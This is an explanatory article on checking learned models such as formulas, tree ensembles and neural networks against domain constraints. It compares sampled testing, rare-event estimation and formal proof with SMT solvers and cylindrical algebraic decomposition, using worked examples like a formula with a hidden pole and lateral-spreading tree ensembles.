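# Checking learned models against domain constraints: sampled tests and formal proof over the whole input domain

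## What does it mean for a learned model to obey a domain constraint?

A learned model is a function that a computer program has fitted to recorded cases, each consisting of inputs and an output. The program adjusts the function until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. People often know something about the right output besides the data. For example, a drug dose may need to rise with the patient's weight (Błądek and Krawiec, 2022, *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints*), and a house price should not fall when the floor area grows (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). A domain constraint is a rule like these, which comes from the subject matter and should hold for every input in a stated range. That range is the input domain, and it usually consists of one interval per input variable.

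Fitting a model to data does not guarantee that it obeys a domain constraint, so this has to be checked. A sampled check evaluates the constraint at finitely many inputs, which may be data points, points on a regular grid or random points. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that the constraint holds for every input in the domain, or to find an input where it fails. An input where the model breaks the constraint is called a counterexample, whichever method finds it.

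### Formulas, trees and networks

The easiest learned model to picture is an explicit formula. Symbolic regression searches for both the structure and the constants of a formula that fits the data, using building blocks such as addition, division or the sine function. The best-known search method, genetic programming, keeps a population of candidate formulas, favours those with small errors, and makes new ones by recombining and altering them. Readers can inspect the resulting formula, but Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) warn in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* that it can still be hard to understand.

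A decision tree makes a series of comparisons, each between one input and a threshold, and then outputs a number. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. A random forest builds its trees independently, whereas the widely used program XGBoost builds each new tree to reduce the error that the earlier ones left. Each comparison splits the input domain at one value of one input, so the ensemble's output is constant within each of finitely many boxes and can jump at their boundaries.

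A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example computes max(0, 2x + 1). Practical networks chain many such units together.

### What a test error covers

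Modellers usually measure a model's quality by its test error, which is its error on data held back from training. The test cases come from the same source as the training cases and lie in the same parts of the input domain, so the test error gives no information about how the model behaves where there are no data.

In *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge*, Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2020) modelled the force of an electromagnet on an iron ball that moves along a rail. They wanted a formula for positions from −0.075 to 0.075 metres, but their 858 measurements covered only −0.027 to 0.027, a little over a third of the range. For the rest, they had prior knowledge of the curve's shape. Ordinary symbolic regression reached a median test error of 3.14 × 10⁻³, as did a version that also penalised departures from the known shape (counting only the runs that gave an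 acceptable model). But the median constraint violation, a mean squared amount, was 5.6 for the ordinary version and 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the version with the penalty.

Training data can also be misleading in regions it covers. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, trained an XGBoost model on sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground, typically towards a riverbank, after shaking has liquefied the soil. The model classified 84.21% of its test sites correctly, but it had learned that very strong shaking lowers the risk, because 83% of the most strongly shaken training sites had no spreading. Test sites from the same earthquake share this skew, so a model that reproduces it still scores well.

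Some regions also have almost no data. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) uses 7,291 sites from the same earthquake and includes a rule for sites that are far from any riverbank and have weak shaking. Only four training sites fall under this rule, so a model could get all four wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. More data would help, but Kubalík and Babuška (2025) caution in *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression* that minimising training error alone can produce inaccurate models even when the dataset is large and diverse.

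### Writing the rule down

Checking a rule requires a precise statement of it. The common form is:

for all x in D: if Pre(x), then Post(x, f(x))

Here D is the input domain and f is the learned model. Pre, the precondition, is a condition on the input. Post, the postcondition, is a condition on the output and may also refer to the input. Błądek and Krawiec use this form for formulas, and *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification for neural networks, uses it for networks. Where the precondition is false, the constraint allows any output. In Albarghouthi's toy example, the model is x + 1, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition is that the output is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so 0.1 is a counterexample.

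Most constraints in practice belong to a handful of types.

| Type | Plain example | Condition on the model f | Outputs involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | A predicted life expectancy never exceeds 120 years | f(x) ≤ 120 | 1 |
| Monotonicity | Delivery cost does not fall as distance grows | if x ≤ x′ then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | 2 |
| Symmetry | Gravity between two bodies is the same if their masses change places | f(m₁, m₂, r) = f(m₂, m₁, r) | 2 |
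| Convexity | Each extra unit of output costs at least as much as the one before | f(tx + (1−t)x′) ≤ t·f(x) + (1−t)·f(x′), for t from 0 to 1 | 3 |
| Equality at a point | The magnet exerts no sideways force on a ball directly above it | f(0) = 0 | 1 |
| Compound condition | A site more than 2.5 km from a riverbank, with shaking below 0.35 g, gets no prediction of spreading | if distance > 2.5 and shaking < 0.35 then f(x) ≤ 0 | 1 |

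(In the last row f is a risk score, and a positive score means a prediction of spreading.)

A bound, an equality at a point, or a compound condition like the one in the table applies to one input at a time, so checking it at an input takes one evaluation of the model. Monotonicity, symmetry and convexity relate the outputs at different inputs. For these constraints, the x in the general form stands for a pair of inputs, together with the mixing weight t for convexity, and a counterexample is a choice of these values that violates the constraint.

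Kumar's monotonicity rule applies to a model with four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the riverbank, slope and peak shaking. It compares a pair of cases that differ only in shaking, so five numbers describe each pair. The other three inputs must match because the rule does not require strongly shaken sites to have more spreading overall. Hsiao and Rathje's work with Kumar found one cluster of strongly shaken sites in Christchurch that had no spreading, and these sites were on higher ground and further from the river. The rule is about the same site under stronger shaking, and observations of a single earthquake never contain that comparison.

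Derivatives can also express these rules for smooth functions. Kronberger and colleagues write "increasing in x₁" as ∂f/∂x₁ ≥ 0 throughout the domain, and they handle convexity through second derivatives. This replaces a comparison of two inputs with a condition on one, but it requires differentiating the model. It does not work for tree ensembles, because their output is constant inside each box. The derivative is therefore zero wherever it exists, and an ensemble whose output drops at every edge as x₁ increases would still satisfy the condition.

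Small differences in wording matter too. Błądek and Krawiec define monotonicity with a strict inequality, which requires the output to rise whenever the input does. No tree ensemble can satisfy that over a continuous domain. Kumar uses ≤, which permits flat stretches. A monotone model can also break rules about what it predicts at particular inputs. Another of Kumar's rules forbids a prediction of spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, and a model whose score falls steadily with depth can still break this rule by having a positive score at 5.01 metres.

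### Two resistors in parallel

Two resistors connected side by side, so that current can flow through either, act together like a single resistor of

f(r₁, r₂) = r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

Resistors of 3 and 6 ohms in parallel have a combined resistance of 2 ohms. The general formula is r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is symmetric because swapping r₁ and r₂ doesn't change the result. The result is also no larger than either resistance, since a second path can only make it easier for current to flow. The formula confirms this, because it multiplies r₁ by r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which is below 1 for positive resistances. The result is therefore below r₁ and, by symmetry, below r₂. Two equal resistors have exactly half the resistance of one. Kubalík and colleagues impose these three constraints for resistances between 0.0001 and 20.

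Suppose a search is given only pairs of similar resistors and returns (r₁ + r₂)/4. For 10 and 12 ohms this gives 5.5, against a true value of about 5.45. The formula is symmetric, and for equal resistors it gives exactly half the resistance of either. But for 2 and 18 ohms it gives 5, which is more than the smaller resistance, while the true value is 1.8. The formula breaks the "no larger than either" rule whenever one resistance is more than three times the other. Such pairs make up about a third of the domain, but a test set of similar resistors would contain none of them.

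A model can obey all the constraints and still be wrong. Half the smaller resistance, min(r₁, r₂)/2, satisfies all three, but for 2 and 18 ohms it gives 1 ohm instead of 1.8. Kubalík and colleagues found the same problem in their magnet experiment, where one trivial formula satisfied every constraint but fitted the data badly.

### Where constraints come from

Many of these constraints come from physics. Besides the resistors, there is a pendulum example that Albarghouthi takes from earlier work, in which a network predicts the pendulum's next state and that state must not have more energy than the present one. Other constraints are safety limits. Błądek and Krawiec observe that if a model's output controls hardware, it will usually have to stay within the interval that the hardware can tolerate. They also list expert knowledge, such as the assumption in marketing that more advertising cannot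 reduce sales. Regulation can also lead to constraints by requiring that decisions be explained. For example, Błądek and Krawiec note that a lender who has to explain a credit model's predictions may need the model to be monotonic in the most important inputs.

These sources do not all carry the same authority. Kumar derives the shaking rule from first principles of soil dynamics but calibrates the thresholds to Christchurch. The 5-metre groundwater limit, for instance, is cautious, because earlier research found that surface effects become negligible at 3 to 4 metres. When a model narrowly breaks such a threshold, an engineer has reason to recheck both the threshold and the model. Albarghouthi argues that specifying properties is harder than verifying them, because choosing the right ones takes a domain expert, and even an expert may miss cases.

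### One failure refutes, but passes do not prove

A constraint applies to every input in D that meets Pre, so a single such input that fails Post refutes it. For example, the pair (2, 18) shows that the formula (r₁ + r₂)/4 violates the constraint, whether the pair came from a grid, a random draw, a guess or a solver. Anyone can recheck this by evaluating the formula once.

Passing at every sampled point does not prove that a model obeys a constraint over the whole domain. For example, the constraint might be f(x) ≤ 0.5 for x between 0 and 1, tested at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points but reaches 1 halfway between neighbours. With a million in place of the 10, the function passes at a million and one evenly spaced points and still fails between them. For any finite list of points in a continuous domain, we can construct a function that passes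 at every listed point and fails elsewhere.

A proof therefore needs some knowledge of how the model behaves between the tested points. For a tree ensemble, we know that the output is constant in each box, so one evaluation per box would settle a bound. This argument depends on the model's structure, and even a billion evaluations would not prove the bound without it if they missed one box. Formal verification uses such structure throughout. A solver combines the model's arithmetic with the negation of the constraint and tries to show that no input satisfies both.

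Kronberger and colleagues call methods that check finitely many points optimistic, because they may accept a model that violates the constraint at an unchecked point. They call methods that compute guaranteed bounds on the model's output pessimistic, because the bounds can be too wide, and the method may then reject a model that obeys the constraint. Haider (2022), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III*, adds that any violation an optimistic method finds is real, and that any model a pessimistic method accepts obeys the constraint.

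## Why can a check at sampled points miss a violation, and how far can sampling be strengthened?

A sampled check misses a violation when none of its points fall in the part of the input domain where the model breaks the constraint. That part can be tiny, even for a short formula such as

f(x) = x + 0.0001 / (x − 0.5037)

Suppose a search has returned this formula for x between 0.1 and 1, and the output must never be negative.

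### A violation between two grid points

The formula is nearly the same as f(x) = x over most of the domain. The extra term changes the output by less than 0.01 unless x is within 0.01 of 0.5037, and fifty random test points have about a one in three chance of all missing that interval. If they all miss it and the true relation is y = x, the test error will be very low.

At x = 0.5037 the denominator is zero and the formula has no value. Mathematicians call such a point a pole. Just to the left of it, the denominator is a very small negative number, so the extra term is large and negative. To find where it outweighs x, let d be the distance to the left of the pole. The output is negative when

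d × (0.5037 − d) < 0.0001

which holds for d below about 0.0002. (It also holds for x below about 0.0002, but that is outside the domain.) The formula is therefore negative from about 0.50350 to 0.50370. At 0.5036, for example, the extra term is −1 and the output is −0.4964. The interval makes up some 0.022% of the domain.

A regular grid of 1,001 points from 0.1 to 1 has a step of 0.0009, more than four times the width of this interval. The grid points on either side of the violation are 0.5032 and 0.5041, where the outputs are 0.303 and 0.754. The lowest output on the whole grid is 0.0998, at x = 0.1, so the formula passes at all 1,001 points. Someone who plotted the outputs would probably notice that they climb by about 0.0009 per step over most of the domain, but near the pole they fall from 0.431 to 0.303 and then jump to 0.754. A check that records only pass or fail does not show this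 pattern.

A grid whose step is smaller than the interval cannot miss it, and here about 4,530 points are enough. But to choose such a step, the tester would have to know the width of the violation beforehand. If 0.0001 were replaced with 0.00000001, the interval would be ten thousand times narrower and the grid would need about 45 million points. In one published case with four inputs, a grid of 1.6 billion points missed a violation because it tested only 200 values per input.

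### What a clean random sample shows

Let p be the share of the domain where the model breaks the constraint. One random point misses the violation with probability 1 − p, so n independent random points all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For the pole formula, p is 0.00022, so a check at 1,000 random points has about an 80% chance of missing the violation. A 95% chance of detection requires (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 13,600 points. A 99% chance requires about 20,900. Common violations take far fewer points to find. The resistor formula (r₁ + r₂)/4 breaks its rule on about a third of the domain, so eight random pairs have a 96% chance of revealing a violation.

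In practice the tester does not know p and has to infer a bound on it from the test results. Suppose n random points all pass. If (1 − p)ⁿ were less than 0.05, this result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the tester can rule out such values of p with 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the remaining values of p are those below about 3/n. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three.

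Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is free of the effect, and recommends 3/n as an upper limit on the effect's probability. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and notes that regulators require it. It also points out that treating the limit as an estimate can, paradoxically, produce a frequency that is much too high.

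If 1,000 sampled points show no violation by the pole formula, the rule of three puts p, the probability that a sampled point violates the constraint, below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound is correct, at nearly 14 times the true value of p, but the formula still violates the constraint. The rule limits how common violations are under the sampling distribution, but it cannot show that there are none, because 3/n is above zero for every n.

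The limit of 3/n applies only under the distribution the tester samples from. If the tester draws only pairs of similar resistors, (r₁ + r₂)/4 never fails, but the limit is then valid only for similar pairs. The rule also assumes independent random points, so it does not apply to a grid or to points used to build the model. Some learning methods penalise violations at sampled points, which tends to remove the violations there, so a pass at those points is little evidence about the rest of the domain.

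*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), which trains a neural network to price catastrophe bonds, explains why p, the probability that a random draw lands on a violation, cannot be zero if a model with a continuous derivative violates monotonicity. If the derivative has the wrong sign at one point, it also has the wrong sign in a small neighbourhood, so a distribution that gives every region some probability gives the violation some too. The average penalty over that distribution is therefore zero only if there is no violation. But the average over finitely many draws can be zero even when the true average is not. Continuity guarantees that p is positive but gives no lower limit for it.

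Some constraints can be violated only on a set with zero volume. For example, the rule f(0) = 0 applies to a single input, and a uniform random draw from an interval has probability zero of picking it, so the tester has to include that point deliberately.

### Why data points are the worst sample

Violations are concentrated where data are sparse, so a check on the training or test data covers few of the points where they are likely to occur. Fitting pulls the model's outputs towards the recorded ones at the training inputs. If the recorded cases obey the constraint, a model that fits them closely will therefore nearly obey it at those inputs, and most test inputs lie close by.

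*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) fits ordinary neural networks to noisy samples of log(x), which always rises, with no data in some stretches. The networks followed the noise, so their outputs sometimes fell as x increased, and in the empty stretches their behaviour was sometimes unpredictable. Beyond the end of the data, the noise in the last one or two points largely determined the curve. The problem gets worse with more input variables and sparser data.

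Models often have trouble near the edges of the domain because data tend to be sparse there. In *Learning with Physical Constraints* (2025), a model reconstructed a flow field from 298 velocity measurements with 30% noise. The overall error was below 6%, but the largest errors were near the boundaries, where there were fewer measurements. These were prediction errors rather than constraint violations, and the model was fitted with physical constraints. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier experiments that formulas learned without constraints are highly likely to behave incorrectly even when the data contain no noise.

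A model can also fit every data point and still break a rule that the data obey. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank's records of five loan applicants, in which a longer employment contract always goes with an equal or larger loan. Their decision tree classifies all five applicants correctly. But for a childless applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars, it predicts a high loan at a contract length of 9 and a medium loan at 10. The high prediction comes from the branch for short contracts and incomes of at least 30,000, which contains none of the five applicants.

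Real data also rarely contain the matched pairs that a monotonicity test needs. One workaround is to compare neighbouring predictions. *DIM* (2025) trains neural networks with a penalty on non-monotonic behaviour and scores them by the share of adjacent prediction pairs that follow the expected trend. The score is useful for comparing models, and *DIM* uses it to help choose the strength of the penalty. However, even a perfect score would not rule out violations outside the pairs tested.

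### Placing the points deliberately

The easiest improvement is to choose points where violations are likely. Martinek, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Shape Constraints in Symbolic Regression Using Penalized Least Squares*, keep the points for checking constraints separate from the data points. One of their test problems is the bell curve as a function of position θ and width σ. The data cover θ from −5 to 5, but the constraint points extend from −100 to 100, spaced logarithmically so that some lie very close to the centre and others far outside the data. One constraint, that the curve gets lower as σ grows, holds only at the centre, so all its points have θ = 0.

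That is a sensible layout, although each constraint gets only five points per run.

A tester can also demand a safety margin, for instance an output of at least 0.05 at every sampled point when the constraint requires only 0. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) add such margins in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* because they train on finitely many points. Their networks help to show that a controlled machine will settle near its resting state. They also sample the boundary of the domain separately because one of their conditions applies there. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) reports that training against violations at random points left the verified bound slightly below zero until the penalty included a small positive constant as a margin.

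Margins help with shallow violations, but not with narrow, deep ones like the pole. Despite the pole, the formula would pass the 1,001-point grid with a margin of 0.09.

### Searching for the worst input

The tester can search for a violation instead of relying on sampled points to hit one. For the constraint f(x) ≥ 0, the tester looks for the input with the lowest output. One way is gradient descent, which computes the slope at the current input, takes a step downhill and repeats.

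The slope of the pole formula is 1 − 0.0001/(x − 0.5037)², which is negative only within 0.01 of the pole. A descent that starts between 0.4937 and 0.5037 therefore moves right, towards the pole, and reaches the violation if its steps are small enough. Descents from other places end at 0.1 or at 0.5137, where the output is positive. The range of successful starting points is about 50 times as wide as the violation, so about 270 random starts give a 95% chance of finding it. But each start takes many steps, and with fifty steps per start the search would need about as many evaluations as the 13,600 random points. The tester can also start from suspicious places, such as the dip in the grid values at 0.5032, and then a single descent may be enough.

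Gradient descent cannot guide the search on tree ensembles because their slope is zero inside every box. Evolutionary search still works because it needs only the model's outputs. It resembles genetic programming, but evolves a population of inputs and favours those closest to breaking the constraint.

Either search can stop at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest in the domain. Haider and colleagues note that finding the true minimum of a nonlinear model is often NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve all such problems in reasonable time as they get larger. A search that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence of compliance, though usually stronger than finding none at the same number of random points.

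How much better can be seen in an experiment by Sharma and Wehrheim. They took nine learning algorithms and ten datasets, which gave them 90 models, and looked for violations of monotonicity with three methods:

- Property-based testing generates random pairs of inputs that ought to obey the rule.
- Adaptive random testing does the same but spreads the pairs out, by generating a pool of candidates and keeping the one furthest from all earlier pairs.
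- Their own method fits a decision tree to the model's predictions. It then asks an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution, for pairs that violate the rule in the tree. It tries these pairs on the real model, and if they all turn out to be false alarms, it adds the real predictions to the tree's training data and starts again.

Each method had a budget of about 1,000 tests per model. Property-based testing found violations in 42 models, adaptive random testing in 58 and the directed method in 68. Two of the 68 were LightGBM models, built in a mode that should produce only monotone models. The other methods found no violation in any LightGBM model. On those two LightGBM models, the directed method had to refit its tree 18 and 35 times on average, far more than for most other models.

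The directed method also missed nine models that random testing caught. All nine came from two datasets on which the models had low accuracy, and the decision tree apparently approximated them poorly. So at least 77 of the 90 models broke the rule, and no method found them all. Nobody knows whether the other 13 were monotone. If the solver finds no violation in the tree, that proves only that the tree obeys the rule, and the model itself may still break it.

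### Estimating how rare a violation is

For some purposes it is enough to know that violations are extremely rare. Plain random sampling is a slow way to establish this, because a limit of one in a billion takes three billion clean points. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a technique called multi-level splitting, which breaks one very small probability into a product of moderate ones. It needs a score that is zero or more when the model breaks the constraint and rises as an input gets closer to doing so. For f(x) ≥ 0, the score could be −f(x). The procedure then runs as follows:

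1. Draw, say, 10,000 random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again, and move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then work out what fraction of the inputs violate the constraint.

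Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If 30% of the inputs violate the constraint after six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. If no input violates the constraint, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report an estimate of zero.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties for the network, which is small enough that formal verification could settle them all. It showed that 172 fail somewhere and 328 hold. Random sampling with ten billion points per property found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. Splitting found one for all 172, and took about three seconds per property where random sampling took three minutes. Neither method raised a false alarm on the other 328, because a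 sampled check reports a violation only when it finds a counterexample. Webb and colleagues also applied splitting to an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took between five and fifteen minutes.

The technique also applies beyond networks of this kind. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) estimates the probability that a model's output exceeds a threshold, for random forests as well as networks. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to simulated drives of an automated car. The method discards drives that stay too far from a violation and replaces them by rerunning part of a drive.

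Splitting depends on the score leading towards the violation, which can fail, as it does with the pole formula. Apart from the outputs next to the pole, the formula's lowest outputs are near x = 0.1. The first round keeps the inputs with the lowest tenth of outputs: those from 0.1 to about 0.19, and those in an interval about 0.0003 wide beside the pole. If the procedure starts with 1,000 inputs, there is a 70% chance that none of them is in that narrow interval. The remaining inputs then move towards 0.1, where the output never drops below 0.0998, and the procedure reports zero unless a random move lands beside the pole. Plain sampling with 1,000 points has an 80% chance of missing the violation, so splitting gains very little here.

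Webb and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result is statistical, so violations may still exist with a probability below the threshold or on a set with zero volume. They argue that most applications tolerate some risk, and that a probability is more informative about a flawed network than a bare "not verified". This is convincing when inputs arise by chance, but much less so when someone deliberately searches for a bad input. They accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

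### When a grid becomes a proof

A finite set of points can prove a constraint if there is a known limit on how fast the model's output changes. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit. It guarantees that for any two inputs x and y in the domain,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Suppose the constraint is f(x) ≥ 0, and the output changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. If the output is at least m at every grid point and every input is within r of a grid point, the output is at least m − L × r everywhere. The constraint is therefore guaranteed to hold over the whole domain if r is at most m/L.

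Suppose L = 10 and m = 0.1, so r can be at most 0.01. With one input between 0 and 1, each point covers a stretch of 0.02, and 50 points are enough. With n inputs, each point covers a small cube around it, and the corners, which are furthest away, are √n/2 times the side length from the centre. The sides must therefore shrink to 0.02/√n, and the number of points is (50√n)ⁿ.

| Inputs | Side of each cube | Points needed | Time at a billion evaluations per second |
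|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 50 | 50 nanoseconds |
| 2 | 0.014 | about 5,000 | 5 microseconds |
| 4 | 0.010 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 0.008 | 3.4 × 10¹² | 56 minutes |
| 8 | 0.007 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5 years |
| 10 | 0.006 | 10²² | 310,000 years |

Wei and colleagues derive a worst-case count of the same form for a method that keeps halving boxes until it can settle them. In their experiments, a proof that used only the Lipschitz constant took 0.16 seconds for a pendulum with two inputs, but had not finished after four hours for a cart balancing a pole, with four inputs. When they also used the slope at the centre of each box and limits on how fast the slope can change, the proof for the cart took 0.35 seconds. With this extra information, the error in each box shrinks with at least the square of the box's size, and the exponent in the worst-case count drops from n to n/2, though the growth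 is still exponential.

In random sampling, the number of inputs matters only through its effect on p, because it does not appear in (1 − p)ⁿ. The same 13,600 points have a 95% chance of hitting a violation that fills 0.022% of the domain, whether the domain has one dimension or a hundred. But p usually shrinks as inputs are added. A violation that extends over a tenth of the range of each input fills 10% of a one-dimensional domain but only one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional one, where finding it would take some 30 billion random points. This is why Haider and colleagues say that sampled checks scale badly. If the constraint fails whenever one particular input is high, whatever the other inputs are, p stays the same and extra inputs do not increase the number of points needed.

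The covering argument also requires L to bound the slope over the whole domain. Wei and colleagues guarantee this by building their networks from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and then scaling the result. An L estimated from sampled slopes can be too small. For the pole formula, the steepest slope between neighbouring points on the 1,001-point grid is about 500, but the actual slope at 0.5036 is about −10,000. It steepens without limit closer to the pole, so this formula has no finite L. Tree ensembles have none either, unless their output is constant, because the output jumps at the edges of the boxes.

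Even with a valid L, the argument fails without a margin. As m shrinks towards zero, the number of points needed grows without limit, so a grid cannot prove f(x) ≥ 0 for a model that touches zero in the domain. The functions of Wei and colleagues are zero at the machine's resting state, and their proof leaves out a small ball around that state. Monotonicity has the same problem. A proof by covering would check the derivative, using a limit on how fast it changes, and any flat stretch in the model would reduce the margin to zero.

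Some models obey their constraint, but no such grid can prove it. For example, x + 0.0001/(x − 0.5037)² also has a pole, so it has no finite L. One line of algebra still proves that it is positive on [0.1, 1] wherever it is defined, because x and the square are both positive there.

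## How does a solver prove a constraint over a whole domain?

A solver proves a constraint by showing that no counterexample can exist. The user writes the model as a formula, adds the negation of the constraint, and runs the solver on the two together. In terms of the precondition and postcondition, the solver has to find

an x in D for which Pre(x) is true and Post(x, f(x)) is false

If there is no such x, the constraint holds on the whole domain.

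### What the answers mean

An SMT solver answers "satisfiable" when it has found values that make a formula true, and "unsatisfiable" when it has shown that no such values exist. *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Krawiec, Błądek and Swan, 2017) gives small examples of both. The conditions x < y, y < z and z < x are unsatisfiable, because together they imply x < x. This argument rules out infinitely many triples of numbers without trying any of them. If each < is replaced with ≤, the conditions become satisfiable, for instance by x = y = z = 0.

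If the solver returns "satisfiable" for a verification query, the values it found are a counterexample to the constraint. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the constraint is proved, provided that the formula matches the model. If it returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the constraint is neither proved nor refuted, however long the solver ran.

The proof is valid only if the solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" is correct. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) call SMT solvers sound in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* because the solvers cannot give this answer when a solution exists. A solver is complete if it also reaches a correct yes or no on every query, given enough time. Whether a complete solver is possible depends on the functions in the formula.

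### The pole formula as a query

Take the formula that passed the 1,001-point grid:

f(x) = x + 0.0001 / (x − 0.5037)

The constraint is f(x) ≥ 0 for x between 0.1 and 1, so the solver checks whether any x in that range gives f(x) < 0. Multiplying the inequality by x − 0.5037 removes the division, but this factor is negative below the pole at x = 0.5037, which reverses the inequality there.

To the right of the pole the factor is positive, and the query becomes

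x(x − 0.5037) + 0.0001 < 0

Both terms on the left are positive there, so this has no solution. To the left of the pole the factor is negative, which reverses the inequality:

x(x − 0.5037) + 0.0001 > 0

At x = 0.5036 the left-hand side is about 0.00005, so the solver can return 0.5036, where f is −0.4964. (The user also has to decide whether the missing value at the pole itself counts as a violation.)

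A solver can find this point, which 1,001 evenly spaced test points missed, by using the roots of the polynomial on the left-hand side. A polynomial can change sign only at a root, and this one has roots at about 0.0002 and 0.50350. Only the second lies between 0.1 and the pole, so testing one point on each side of it determines the sign throughout that interval. The polynomial is −0.061 at 0.3 and positive at 0.5036.

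The polynomial has no root on the smaller domain from 0.1 to 0.5, and it is negative at 0.3, so it is negative on the whole domain. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, which proves that f is never negative there.

### Trees as nested if-then-else terms

A decision tree translates directly into a formula, because every comparison in it is an "if". Kumar works through an example with two small trees for lateral spreading. The first tree uses groundwater depth in metres and shaking in g, and the second uses distance to the riverbank in kilometres:

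h₁ = if depth < 2.5, then (if shaking < 0.42, then 0.3, else 0.5), else (if shaking < 0.42, then −0.1, else 0.05)

h₂ = if distance < 1.0, then 0.2, else −0.3

The model's score is h₁ + h₂. Kumar's groundwater rule forbids a positive score at depths greater than 5 metres, so the solver checks whether any site has depth > 5 and h₁ + h₂ > 0.

A depth above 5 is also above 2.5, which rules out the outputs 0.3 and 0.5. That leaves two outputs for each tree and four possible scores:

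| | Distance below 1 km | Distance 1 km or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking below 0.42 g | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Shaking 0.42 g or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Both scores in the first column break the rule. Kumar's counterexample has a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 km and shaking of 0.45 g, and its score is 0.25. If the rule covered only sites at least 1 km from a riverbank, the remaining scores would be −0.4 and −0.25. The query would then be unsatisfiable, which would prove the narrower rule for every depth above 5 metres and every level of shaking.

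Nobody could write out such a table for a real ensemble. Kumar's has 100 trees, each with up to five levels of comparisons, and a total of 2,380 leaves (the end points that hold the output values). In principle, any leaf of one tree can combine with any leaf of another. An SMT solver avoids listing all the combinations. One part of the solver chooses a branch at each comparison, and another checks whether the resulting inequalities can all be true at once. If they cannot, as with depth > 5 and depth < 2.5, the solver records the conflict and skips every combination that contains it.

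The inequalities are all linear, meaning they contain only sums of inputs multiplied by constants. The solver always terminates because there are finitely many branch choices and a standard procedure decides the inequalities for each one. ReLU networks also lead to linear arithmetic.

The solver can still take a long time to finish. Kumar used Z3, a solver from Microsoft, and a check on the 100 trees typically took less than five seconds. He also verified an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up step functions of one input and lookup tables over two. Its lookup tables alone became about 23,400 if-then-else terms, and the slowest query took about 22 minutes.

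### Polynomials and ratios

The argument about roots extends to polynomials in several variables, and to ratios of polynomials once the denominators are multiplied out. Ábrahám, Davenport and colleagues (2020) trace its history in *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints*. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every such query, but his algorithm was far too slow to use. In 1975 George Collins found a faster one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides space into finitely many cells, within which no polynomial in the query changes sign, then tests one point in each cell.

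For a single polynomial such as x² + y² − 1, which is zero on a circle of radius 1, the method works like this:

1. Find the values of x where the picture changes. These are −1 and 1, the left and right edges of the circle.
2. For each stretch of x, find the roots in y. There are none to the left of −1 or to the right of 1, one at each edge, and two in between.
3. Cut at the roots. Between the edges this gives five cells: below the circle, the lower arc, the inside, the upper arc and above the circle. Each edge gives three cells, and each outer stretch gives one.

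The total is 13 cells, so 13 test points decide any query about the sign of this polynomial.

The first step makes the algorithm slow. To remove a variable, the algorithm combines the polynomials in pairs, which produces more polynomials, of higher degree. It then has to combine these to remove the next variable, so the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. To illustrate this kind of growth, a number that starts at 2 and is squared once per variable reaches 65,536 after four variables and over four billion after five.

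The order in which the algorithm removes the variables also affects the number of cells. In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) show a pair of polynomials in x and y that needs 13 cells in one order and 89 in the other. There is no known way to pick the best order without trying them all.

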